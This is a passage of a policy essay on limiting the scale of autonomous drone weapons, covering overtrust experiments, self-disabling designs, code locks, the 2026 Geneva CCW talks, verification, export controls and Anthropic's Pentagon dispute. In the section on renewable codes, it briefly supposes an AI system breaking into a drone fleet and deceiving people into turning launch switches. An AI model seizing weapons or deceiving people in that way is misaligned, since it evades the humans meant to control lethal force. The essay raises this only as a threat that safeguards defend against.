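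The American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how fast a military can work while people still give the orders. Palantir's Maven software combined sensor data and proposed targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Former officials told him that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

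After three weeks the pace was 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). At 500 a day, 600,000 targets would take more than three years. The supply of aircraft and munitions probably limits such a campaign more than approvals do, and cheap drones would raise that limit.

People also defer to machines when they aren't rushed. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed volunteers eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the volunteers could take as long as they liked to say whether it had been an enemy or a civilian. A robot then gave its answer, and the volunteers chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, and its answers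 were random.

When the robot disagreed, the volunteers changed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67.3 per cent in the second, with 423. In the second experiment their accuracy fell from 65.0 per cent to 41.3 per cent, worse than tossing a coin. This can happen because someone who is right 65 per cent of the time, but always gives way to random objections, is right in only 35 per cent of the cases where they switch.

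The volunteers were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to model real military procedures. Nobody told the volunteers whether they had chosen correctly, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was useless. They were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. The experiments undermine the assumption that a person in the chain is an independent check, but they don't show how often a trained officer would defer to a machine.

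*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) warns that "human in the loop" is coming to mean a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. An army could guard against this by capping the number of approvals per operator per hour. It could also slip known false targets into the queue and check that operators reject them, as airports test the staff who watch X-ray screens.

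### Weapons that switch themselves off

An expiry limit makes a weapon shut down after a set time, whether or not anyone can contact it. This would stop forgotten drones from killing people after a war, shorten an accidental attack, and make it harder for drones to wait outside shelters. It does little against a surprise massacre, because a drone with a ten-hour limit can still kill a victim it finds in ten minutes.

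Landmines are the best precedent. The mines protocol of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), amended in 1996, sets maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, typically when its battery runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

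If the 200,000 drones in Aguirre's example met the same standard, up to 20,000 would still be dangerous after the first deadline and up to 200 after the second. The backup is more reliable because an electric weapon can't work without power, whereas a self-destruct mechanism has to work after rough handling. Small drones already have this backup because their batteries run down quickly, but a drone that could recharge itself would not.

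Mechanisms also fail more often in war than on test ranges. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), by Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern, examined an Israeli cluster bomblet with a self-destruct fuse. The bomblet's promoters claimed that fewer than 1 per cent would fail, but evidence from southern Lebanon, where Israel had used it in 2006, suggested about 10 per cent.

### Boundaries in software and in the battery

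A geofence is a boundary stored in a drone's software, which checks the drone's position and keeps it from crossing. A geofence could keep an autonomous weapon away from cities, neighbouring countries and nuclear bases, which would help prevent both accidental massacres and accidental escalation. But a drone that has lost satellite navigation may be unable to determine its position, and jamming of satellite signals is common in war.

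A manufacturer can add or remove geofences across a whole fleet overnight. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, used them for more than a decade. After one of its drones crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015, it sent out an update that blocked flights over central Washington. The geofences prevented many careless flights, but some users found ways round them, and both armies in Ukraine have flown DJI drones with altered software. In January 2025 DJI replaced most of the barriers for American users with warnings, arguing that pilots should be responsible for where they fly.

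Fuel or battery capacity is a firmer limit. A drone that can fly ten kilometres from its launch point can reach at most 314 square kilometres. Covering all the land outside Antarctica would take about 430,000 launch sites, even if the areas they covered fitted together without gaps or overlaps. With a range of 1,000 kilometres, it would take 43. Short range therefore makes a worldwide attack much harder, unless the attacker has enough vehicles to carry the drones forward, but it does little to protect a single city.

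Armies want drones with longer range, so they have little reason to accept short range for its own sake. A state that agreed to a limit would also worry that its enemy had not.

### Locks and codes

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear warheads in Europe, where he feared that an ally or a rogue officer might use one without permission. The locks, called permissive action links, keep a warhead from working until someone enters a code, and later versions disable the warhead after too many wrong attempts. If the code has six digits and the lock allows ten attempts, a thief has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing the code.

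Similar locks on drones would protect a stockpile against terrorists and other thieves. They could also help prevent a coup if two institutions each held half the code. To protect against a faulty update or an intruder on the network, the locks would have to be separate from the software that flies the drones. Otherwise, whoever controlled that software could open the locks too.

Commanders worry that a lock will stop them from firing when they need to. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denies it. British submarine crews can fire their nuclear missiles without a code from ashore, so an attack on London could not prevent a launch.

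These pressures would be stronger for drones. Guards and technicians look after each of the thousands of warheads in a nuclear arsenal, whereas an army may hand out millions of drones to soldiers who need them within minutes. A separate code for each drone would be slow to use, and if a large batch shared one code, a leak would leave the whole batch unprotected.

### Calling a fleet back

A recall signal would let the owner stop an attack after launch. It could end an accidental massacre or a flash war, if commanders learned of the fighting in time and the weapons could still receive the signal.

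The United States fits its long-range missiles with a self-destruct system for test flights, but not when it deploys them with nuclear warheads. One reason is the fear that an enemy could learn the signal and use it. A recall channel into a drone fleet would create the same danger, although an enemy who could only ground the drones would threaten civilians less than one who could redirect them.

Jamming creates a more basic conflict, because armies want autonomy most where radio links fail, but recall needs a link. If designers make a drone carry on when it loses contact, its owner can't stop it, but if they make it land or fly home, the enemy can defeat the whole fleet with jammers. Turchin expected better jamming to push armies towards autonomy, and in Ukraine it has. The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so nobody could have recalled them.

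A cable can keep a drone under human control despite jamming over short distances. Since 2024 both armies in Ukraine have widely used drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which jammers can't affect. The pilot keeps control to the end of the flight, often from ten kilometres away or more. Fibre breaks and tangles, adds weight and requires a pilot for each drone, so it doesn't suit a large swarm. Its use still weakens the claim that jamming leaves an army no choice but autonomy.

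Where no communications link can survive, the owner has to set a weapon's limits before launch. A drone programmed to stop after 20 minutes and stay within five kilometres needs no recall signal to end its attack, but it can still do all its damage in those 20 minutes.

### Machines as the only targets

Autonomous weapons that could attack only machines, such as tanks, missiles and radars, could not hunt people. This restriction would do more than the others to prevent direct massacre. Soldiers and civilians inside or near the targets would still die, as three people did in Zaporizhzhia, but the number of deaths would depend on the number of targets.

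The restriction does much less to prevent nuclear war. The Israeli Harpy, an early autonomous weapon that Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe, searches an area for radars whose exact locations its user doesn't know and destroys any it finds. An early-warning radar for nuclear missiles is also a machine, so a weapon that never targeted people could still hit one of the targets most likely to alarm a nuclear state.

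The sensor affects how easily an owner could undo the restriction. The Harpy homes in on radar signals, which people don't emit, so new software alone could not make it target people. A drone with an ordinary camera can detect people, and only its software keeps it from targeting them. Aguirre notes that armies might quickly repurpose small, versatile weapons for other kinds of target, and that making a non-lethal autonomous weapon lethal might take little more than running the same software on an armed machine.

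A software update could change the targets of a million cameras overnight. Changing a million sensors by hand would take 1,000 mechanics about three weeks of eight-hour days if each sensor took ten minutes. A state could easily manage that, but it would need many people, parts and time, and some of the mechanics would ask what the work was for. Building a restriction into hardware therefore restores some of the dependence on human help that autonomy removes.

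Armies already choose cameras over specialised sensors because cameras are cheap and can be used to recognise almost anything. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite at least 14 models of attack drone whose specifications suggest they can follow or attack individual people autonomously, though makers are often vague about what their software does.

### Different software in different drones

Varying the software protects against common-mode failure. In the earlier example, a million drones share one flaw that makes them all attack the wrong people once in a million years. Suppose instead that ten separate teams each write the software for 100,000 drones, and each group has the same one-in-a-million yearly risk. Some group will now attack the wrong people about once in 100,000 years, ten times as often, but each failure will involve a tenth as many drones. The average number of bad attacks stays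 the same, but the worst likely case is much smaller.

This assumes that the teams make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in a 1986 experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance, partly because different programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. Different teams' drone software would probably have more in common than the students' programs did, since developers use the same public images and basic recognition programs.

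Variety also makes a fleet harder to seize, because an intruder or an AI would have to break into ten systems instead of one. But ten systems need ten sets of updates, and the weakest may be worse than a single well-tested program. Variety doesn't help against an order that the owner sends to every system.

### What testing can establish

Timers, fuel limits and boundaries are simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly and sometimes to prove correct mathematically. Software that recognises targets is much harder to check because nobody can list every scene a camera might record. The instruction to spare women and children depends on such software, so it is the hardest of Turchin's three examples to trust.

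The number of tests limits how low a failure rate they can establish. If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, then by a common rule of thumb we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 200 wrong attacks from 200,000 drones. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

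The rule also works only if the tests resemble the war. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes how US Marines spent six days helping engineers train a system to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to approach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted and two hid under a cardboard box, which worked because the system had learned to recognise people walking. Enemies look for such gaps. Aguirre points out that war is so varied that a weapon could easily face situations its training data didn't cover.

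Recent results give little reason for confidence. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats failed during a US Navy exercise off California in May 2025, and that sailors warned someone could be killed. Reuters reported that in a later trial one drone boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. Recognition software can also fail after successful trials, and the public rarely learns how a weapon performed in its trials.

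Evidence from actual use is scarce and hard to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of AI in Somalia reduced harm, and found that civilian harm rose when the technology arrived. Other things may have changed at the same time, so this doesn't show that AI caused the rise, but it is a reason not to assume that better software will automatically protect civilians.

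### An owner who wants the killing

Design limits can contain accidents, errors and some theft, because in those cases the owner wants the limits to work. A builder who wants mass killing will leave them out, which is easy because a drone without a timer, lock or recall channel is simpler to make. Design rules therefore cannot stop a government or other group that sets out to build a fleet for killing a population.

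A fleet that already exists is a harder case. Its owner may have bought it with limits in place, or a faction may have seized it from a government that had fitted them. To work, the limits would have to withstand attempts to remove them by people who have the weapons, engineers and plenty of time.

A minimum weight would be a limit that software updates couldn't remove. Future of Life Institute's podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021) discusses banning only small anti-personnel autonomous weapons. If a country's autonomous weapons all weighed at least 50 kilograms, 200,000 of them would weigh at least 10,000 tonnes, compared with 20 tonnes at 100 grams each. Heavier weapons would also be easier to see, hear and shoot down. Stored energy is a similar limit, because new software may use a battery more efficiently but can't extend a drone's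 range from ten kilometres to 1,000.

Tamper-resistant hardware offers less certain protection. Makers can design a chip to run only software that carries their digital signature, or to erase its contents if someone opens the case. Phones and game consoles use such methods, and determined users have often defeated them. A state has far more resources than a hobbyist and can replace the chip if altering it fails.

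Defenders of built-in limits can reply that delay is valuable even if the limits eventually fail. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow kept control of the codes needed to use them. Some analysts thought Ukrainian engineers could have gained control of the warheads within a year or two, but Ukraine gave them up, so that estimate was never tested. A faction attempting a coup couldn't wait that long. If it needed even a few weeks and hundreds of technicians to unlock a fleet of autonomous weapons, it would lose surprise, and some of the technicians might refuse or warn others.

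The delay would be longest if the weapons needed regular renewal. Each drone could be built to stop working unless a separate institution, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, issued a new code every month. A leader who seized the fleet would then have a few weeks to use it, replace the locks or force the institution to obey. If each launcher also had a switch that had to be turned by hand, an AI system that broke in over a network would have to deceive or persuade people to turn it.

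Critics of built-in limits can answer that a few weeks are enough for a massacre, and that a leader already in office would have years to prepare. He could appoint loyal people to the institution, order new drones without locks, or claim that war made it necessary to remove the limits. He might even be right, since an enemy that destroyed the institution's offices could disarm the whole army within a month. Buyers also dislike depending on someone else's permission. In March 2025 the American office that runs the F-35 fighter programme had to deny that the jets it sells to allies contain a "kill switch".

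A government can also avoid a limit by changing suppliers. Anthropic's Claude model was part of the Maven system, but the company demanded that the Pentagon not use it for fully automated strikes. The Pentagon objected, and Newsmax reports that by April 2026 the arrangement was ending, with Google, xAI and OpenAI as possible replacements. Anthropic's limit was a condition of use rather than part of the machine, but a government that rejects a drone with built-in limits can likewise look for one without them.

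The critics have the stronger case about a long-established government with its own arms industry, but the defenders have the stronger case about a sudden coup, a thief or a hijacker, provided that the limits are in the hardware and several people would have to help remove them. Even then, the limits have to last through a war, when a fleet is most likely to be large, armed and ready to launch. Armies under fire have repeatedly given up control over their weapons to keep them working.

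## Treaties, national rules and control of supply

States that limit their own weapons want their enemies to accept the same limits, and they usually arrange this by treaty. Most of the legal debate about autonomous weapons concerns how a single weapon behaves, such as whether it can tell a soldier from a civilian. But the danger to whole populations depends more on how many weapons one person can launch at once, and a rule about how each drone behaves may still leave a state free to build ten million of them.

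### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026.

The parties gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons. In 2028 the group will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, and Anews reports that a binding protocol is one possibility. The parties settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

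Many governments wanted more than extended talks. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) and two other campaign groups had asked for a binding protocol within a year. Around 100 countries supported binding rules on a short timetable, according to the AFP report in Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, gives almost the same count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or would accept one, even though its army has a stronger reason than most to want such weapons.

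The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that the weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep people in control, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye said the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, according to another United Nations transcript.

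Deliberately attacking civilians is already a war crime, whatever the weapon, so a treaty that only repeated this would add little. But existing law applies to each attack separately. It doesn't limit how many weapons a state may own, and it allows punishment for a massacre only after the massacre has happened.

The new mandate is stronger than the previous one because the experts must produce an instrument by a fixed date. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Austria had warned in September that more deliberation would not settle the remaining disputes. The mandate does not remove the veto that kept them open, so the states that prevented negotiations this year can still block a protocol in 2028.

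### What the agreed elements would limit

The experts will start from a set of "elements" that they adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's Dutch chair told the United Nations meeting that the elements cover a description of the weapons, the law that applies to them, human judgement and control, ways to reduce risk, and responsibility. He mentioned no cap on the number of weapons and no ban on weapons that attack people.

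An earlier draft, the expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025), would have states refrain from making or stockpiling autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Such language does little to restrict scale. A drone that can lawfully attack a tank passes that test, so a state could stockpile ten million of them without breaking the rule.

One clause of the draft comes closer, advising states to limit the scale of each operation, including "the number of engagements that LAWS [lethal autonomous weapons systems] can undertake autonomously". It gives no figure, and it restricts operations rather than arsenals. If a state allowed 100 attacks per operation, 10,000 operations could still produce a million attacks. Such a limit would be more useful against accidents and flash wars, because commanders would have a chance to find out what was happening when a swarm stopped after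 100 attacks. The draft also says states "should" make the weapons easy to deactivate and confine them to a set area, but it doesn't require either measure.

The adopted text is weaker than earlier versions. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to design, development, ethics, predictability and explainability. A rule on use applies only when a commander is about to attack, whereas a rule on design applies earlier, when a state decides how many weapons to build and what they can do.

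The changes also narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict. The instrument might therefore not apply if a government used a fleet of autonomous weapons to commit genocide against its own citizens in peacetime, although human rights law and the Genocide Convention would still forbid the killing.

The agreed description of the weapons could make it hard to limit their numbers. It covers a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a network, the sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next. Nobody can then be sure in advance which components belong to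 the weapon. A treaty that capped the number of systems would have to specify whether 10,000 drones controlled by one program count as one system or 10,000.

### A ban on targeting people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a treaty that, Anews reports, would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict all others. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) asked states to limit the permitted weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature". A tank or a military radar is military by nature, whereas a house becomes a lawful target only if an army uses it for military purposes, which is much harder for software to judge. Since 2021 the ICRC has also called for limits on the duration, area and scale of use.

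Of the proposals with wide support, the ban on targeting people would do most to prevent a direct massacre. It needs no limit on the number of weapons because it prohibits the kind that lets one person kill more people by buying more machines. It has the same two gaps as a design that can attack only machines. It would not protect early-warning radars, and a software update could make camera-guided drones target people.

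In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument covering autonomous weapons. The vote took place in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, and the ICRC has urged states to act on the resolution. Far more countries backed it than the roughly 100 that wanted binding rules in Geneva, presumably because a vote to start talks commits a government to very little.

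Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as an alternative, because a majority there could start negotiations without Russian or American consent. The treaty banning nuclear weapons began this way. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. A drone treaty made the same way would bind its members and could build a norm, but the largest fleets would probably belong to countries outside it.

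### Proposals aimed at scale

Kallenborn argues that armed, fully autonomous swarms should be classed as weapons of mass destruction because of the harm they could do and their inability to spare civilians. A UN commission's 1948 definition could cover them, since it includes any future weapon comparable in destructive effect to the atomic bomb or the other weapons it lists.

Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would impose few limits by itself, because no treaty bans such weapons in general. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put them in orbit. A Security Council resolution of 2004 obliges states to keep them away from terrorists, but it names only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States would have to write new rules for swarms and decide how large a swarm must be to qualify. An army could evade a threshold of 1,000 coordinating drones by launching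 ten groups of 900. Counting drones also wouldn't be enough to show whether a group qualifies, because whether they coordinate depends on their software.

Limits on drones that are easier to verify generally have to prohibit more of the weapons that armies rely on. Russell and Kallenborn discussed banning only small anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Inspectors could weigh a drone to check its size, but they would also need to know whether it could attack people on its own, because small drones with human pilots would stay legal and both armies in Ukraine have millions of them. A ban on all small armed drones would be far easier to check, but no army at war today would sign it.

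A cap on stockpiles faces the same trade-off, but it has a precedent. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited NATO and the Soviet-led bloc to 20,000 tanks each and also capped their artillery and aircraft. Members destroyed tens of thousands of weapons and let inspectors count the rest. The treaty worked while both sides wanted to reduce their military confrontation, and broke down after Russia suspended its participation in 2007.

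Drones are smaller than tanks and faster to build. Ukraine produces about 27,000 a day, so a country with the same industry and a cap of 100,000 could double its permitted stock in less than four days. A cap would therefore have to cover factories as well as warehouses. States would refuse such a cap because an army that uses up millions of drones a year, as Ukraine's does, can't fight with a stock of 100,000.

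In 2019 seven researchers who disagreed about whether to ban autonomous weapons, including Arkin, Russell and Scharre, published a joint roadmap. They proposed a temporary moratorium on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, with exceptions for some defensive systems and for larger weapons that target arms such as rifles rather than the people holding them. They also called for principles on human involvement, steps to prevent accidental escalation, controls on large sales to criminals and terrorists, and research on reducing civilian harm. They suggested that autonomous systems should not fire first unless a person has explicitly authorised it.

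The roadmap deals with more of the dangers than any other proposal here. Its exception for larger weapons would still leave the cheapest and most numerous machines covered, and its rule about firing first could prevent the first shot of a flash war. A moratorium would also let governments wait for evidence before accepting a permanent ban. But the roadmap does not solve the problem of checking compliance, which matters as much for a temporary halt as for a permanent one.

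### How inspectors could tell

A piloted drone and an autonomous one may be identical except for their software. Inspectors could test a random sample of a state's drones, and even a small sample could reveal a large hidden force. If one drone in 100 carries forbidden software, inspectors who test 300 have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300). In a stock of ten million, one in 100 amounts to a hidden force of 100,000. To have the same chance of detecting a force of 10,000, inspectors would need to test about 3,000 drones.

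The result of a software inspection holds only until the next update. A state could show inspectors drones that comply in the morning and install the forbidden program that evening. It would also hesitate to show a foreign inspector the code that guides its weapons, since anyone who understood the code could learn to defeat the weapons.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial answer in 2013. Each time an operator approves an attack, the control station would save the video, the order and the time in a file. It would then compute a short code from the file. The code would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The state would keep the file secret and deposit the code with an international body. If another country later claimed that a machine had acted alone, the state could release the file, and inspectors could recompute the code to confirm that nobody had changed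 the file.

This would help an honest state prove that a person approved a disputed attack. It couldn't show that the person had thought about the decision, and a drone sent out secretly would leave no record. The evidence would also come only after the attack, too late to save the victims of a massacre.

Signs of preparation would be more useful for preventing mass killing. Intelligence agencies could look for automated launchers that hold thousands of drones ready to take off together, especially if a country has too few pilots and control stations to fly them. The ratio of drones to pilots would be weak evidence on its own. Ukraine makes hundreds of drones a year for each pilot, because most of the drones fly only once. A large force ready to launch all at once is harder to explain, although a state that feared a surprise attack might build one for defence.

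### Three weapons that states gave up

Biological, chemical and landmine treaties all ban a class of weapon, with very different arrangements for checking.

| Treaty | How members check compliance | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No inspectorate | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for about twenty years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Inspectors visit stockpiles and factories | Members destroyed all declared stocks, over 72,000 tonnes, by 2023; Syria joined and went on using chemical weapons |
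| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Members report on themselves | Members destroyed more than 55 million mines; the United States, Russia and China never joined |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest warning of how a treaty on autonomous drones could fail. A plant that makes vaccines can also grow dangerous microbes, so outsiders had trouble telling a lawful plant from an unlawful one. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the real cause until 1992. Software for drones would be easier to hide than a laboratory, and it could not cause an accidental outbreak that might expose a violation.

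The biological and chemical weapons treaties limit quantity as well as type. They permit dangerous materials for peaceful purposes only in amounts that those purposes justify, and the chemical treaty lets a state hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals. A drone treaty could similarly forbid stocks larger than defence requires, but armies can now justify millions of drones, and a country that expected a war like Ukraine's could justify almost any number.

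Inspection made the Chemical Weapons Convention much stronger. Chemical weapons leave traces that a laboratory can find, and destroying a stockpile is a slow industrial process that inspectors can watch. Much of the chemical industry also supported the treaty, which restricts trade with countries outside it. Drone makers might also cooperate with a treaty if membership gave them access to markets, but inspectors would find no trace of which program a drone had previously run.

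The landmine treaty offers the most useful legal model. It bans mines that a person sets off by stepping on them or coming near. A Claymore, which throws out metal fragments, is illegal if the victim triggers it with a tripwire but legal if a soldier triggers it by command. States have already accepted a ban that depends on whether a person decides to set off the weapon. They had no inspectors and relied on public shame and on journalists and campaign groups that investigated violations.

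That pressure has limits. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, had given up mines when war seemed remote, but announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty because they feared an invasion. The chemical and biological bans were also easier to accept because many generals thought the weapons unreliable and of little use against a prepared enemy. Small drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, so a treaty that banned them would have far less support from soldiers. A ban on autonomous attacks against people would let armies keep their piloted drones, so it is the most likely of the proposals for limiting scale to be accepted, but it would still be hard to verify.

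### National rules

The United States has the most detailed rules of the three largest military powers. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Designers must also ensure that a weapon finishes its attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else stops or requests instructions. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in a June 2026 memorandum.

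Under the 2023 version, three top officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. These reviews cover testing, safeguards against failure and legality, among other things. Weapons that defend ships and bases from sudden attack under an operator's supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

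The review could catch an unreliable weapon before it reached the field, reducing the risk of a common-mode failure. But once officials approve a type of weapon, the directive doesn't limit how many the Pentagon may buy. Congress requires an annual report on approvals and deployments until 2029. Lawmakers could use these reports to ask how many weapons are being bought and could refuse to fund a very large fleet, so the budget may limit scale more effectively than the directive.

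China has been more sympathetic to a ban, but only a narrow one. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese paper described an "unacceptable" weapon as one that is lethal, works with no human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and can learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must meet all of these conditions to be banned, a swarm of any size falls outside the ban if it has a recall signal. In September 2026 China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

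Russia accepts the principle of human control but rejects any common standard for it. In its view, a commander who chooses an area and a type of target before launch might count as being in control. A state could then say that the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was under human control. Russia, China and the United States all endorse human control in some form, but none has announced a limit on how many autonomous weapons it will build.

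### Nuclear promises and a line for incidents

Promises about nuclear weapons are narrower, but both the United States and China have made them. The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep people in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control that decision.

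These promises apply to arsenals that can already kill hundreds of millions of people, so they address the scale of casualties more directly than most drone rules do. They are easy to make, since no leader wants to give up the power to decide. Nobody can verify them, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most secret systems. They also don't restrict drones or AI systems that give advice.

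In September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents. If a drone fired by mistake, its government could use the channel to tell the other that nobody had ordered the attack. But the other government might not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

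A call between governments takes minutes even when it goes through, and a clash between automated systems may spread faster than that. Agreed rules of behaviour would help before any call was made. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which required their ships to keep clear of each other and not simulate attacks. Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Each side could see, without inspecting any software, whether the other's drones kept their distance, so this is one of the few proposals for autonomous weapons under which states could easily verify compliance.

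### Parts and exports

Export controls could limit how many drones a buyer acquires without requiring anyone to inspect the drones' software. A person can buy ten drones almost anywhere, but an order for parts for 200,000 should attract attention. The 2019 roadmap proposed controls on large transfers for this reason. Such controls would work best against terrorist groups, which have no factories and would have to buy in bulk.

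Existing controls suit larger weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement made in 1987 among supplier countries, is strictest about missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A small attack drone falls far short of that. Its motors, cameras and batteries are also used in toys, farm equipment and delivery aircraft, so banning their sale would greatly harm ordinary trade.

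China has the most influence over drone supply because its factories make so many of the parts. It has restricted exports of some drones and components since 2023, yet Chinese parts still reach both armies in Ukraine. Its government could probably reduce the world's drone output more than any treaty now under discussion. But it would have to give up sales and influence, and other countries would build their own factories, as several are already trying to do. Export controls also do not limit China's own fleet.

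Companies' own restrictions have also let supplies through. In April 2022 DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, but both armies went on using its drones. Later that year, six robot makers led by Boston Dynamics promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. Such a promise can slow a buyer who needs a particular machine, but an army that wants a million cheap drones can choose from many suppliers.

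### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies have more bargaining power when only a few of them can supply what an army wants. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 tested that power. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that current AI models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons in principle.

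On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case.

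OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The company said its models would not direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. This condition may rule out very little, because the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon can also change that policy.

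One company's refusal therefore delayed the Pentagon and deprived it of a supplier, but did not deny it the technology. A joint refusal by every leading company would have more effect, at least until the government trained its own models or forced a company to cooperate. Even a joint refusal would mainly affect software that plans operations or directs large forces. The Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia found its target with a small recognition program on a consumer computer, and an army can build many such drones without any AI company's permission.
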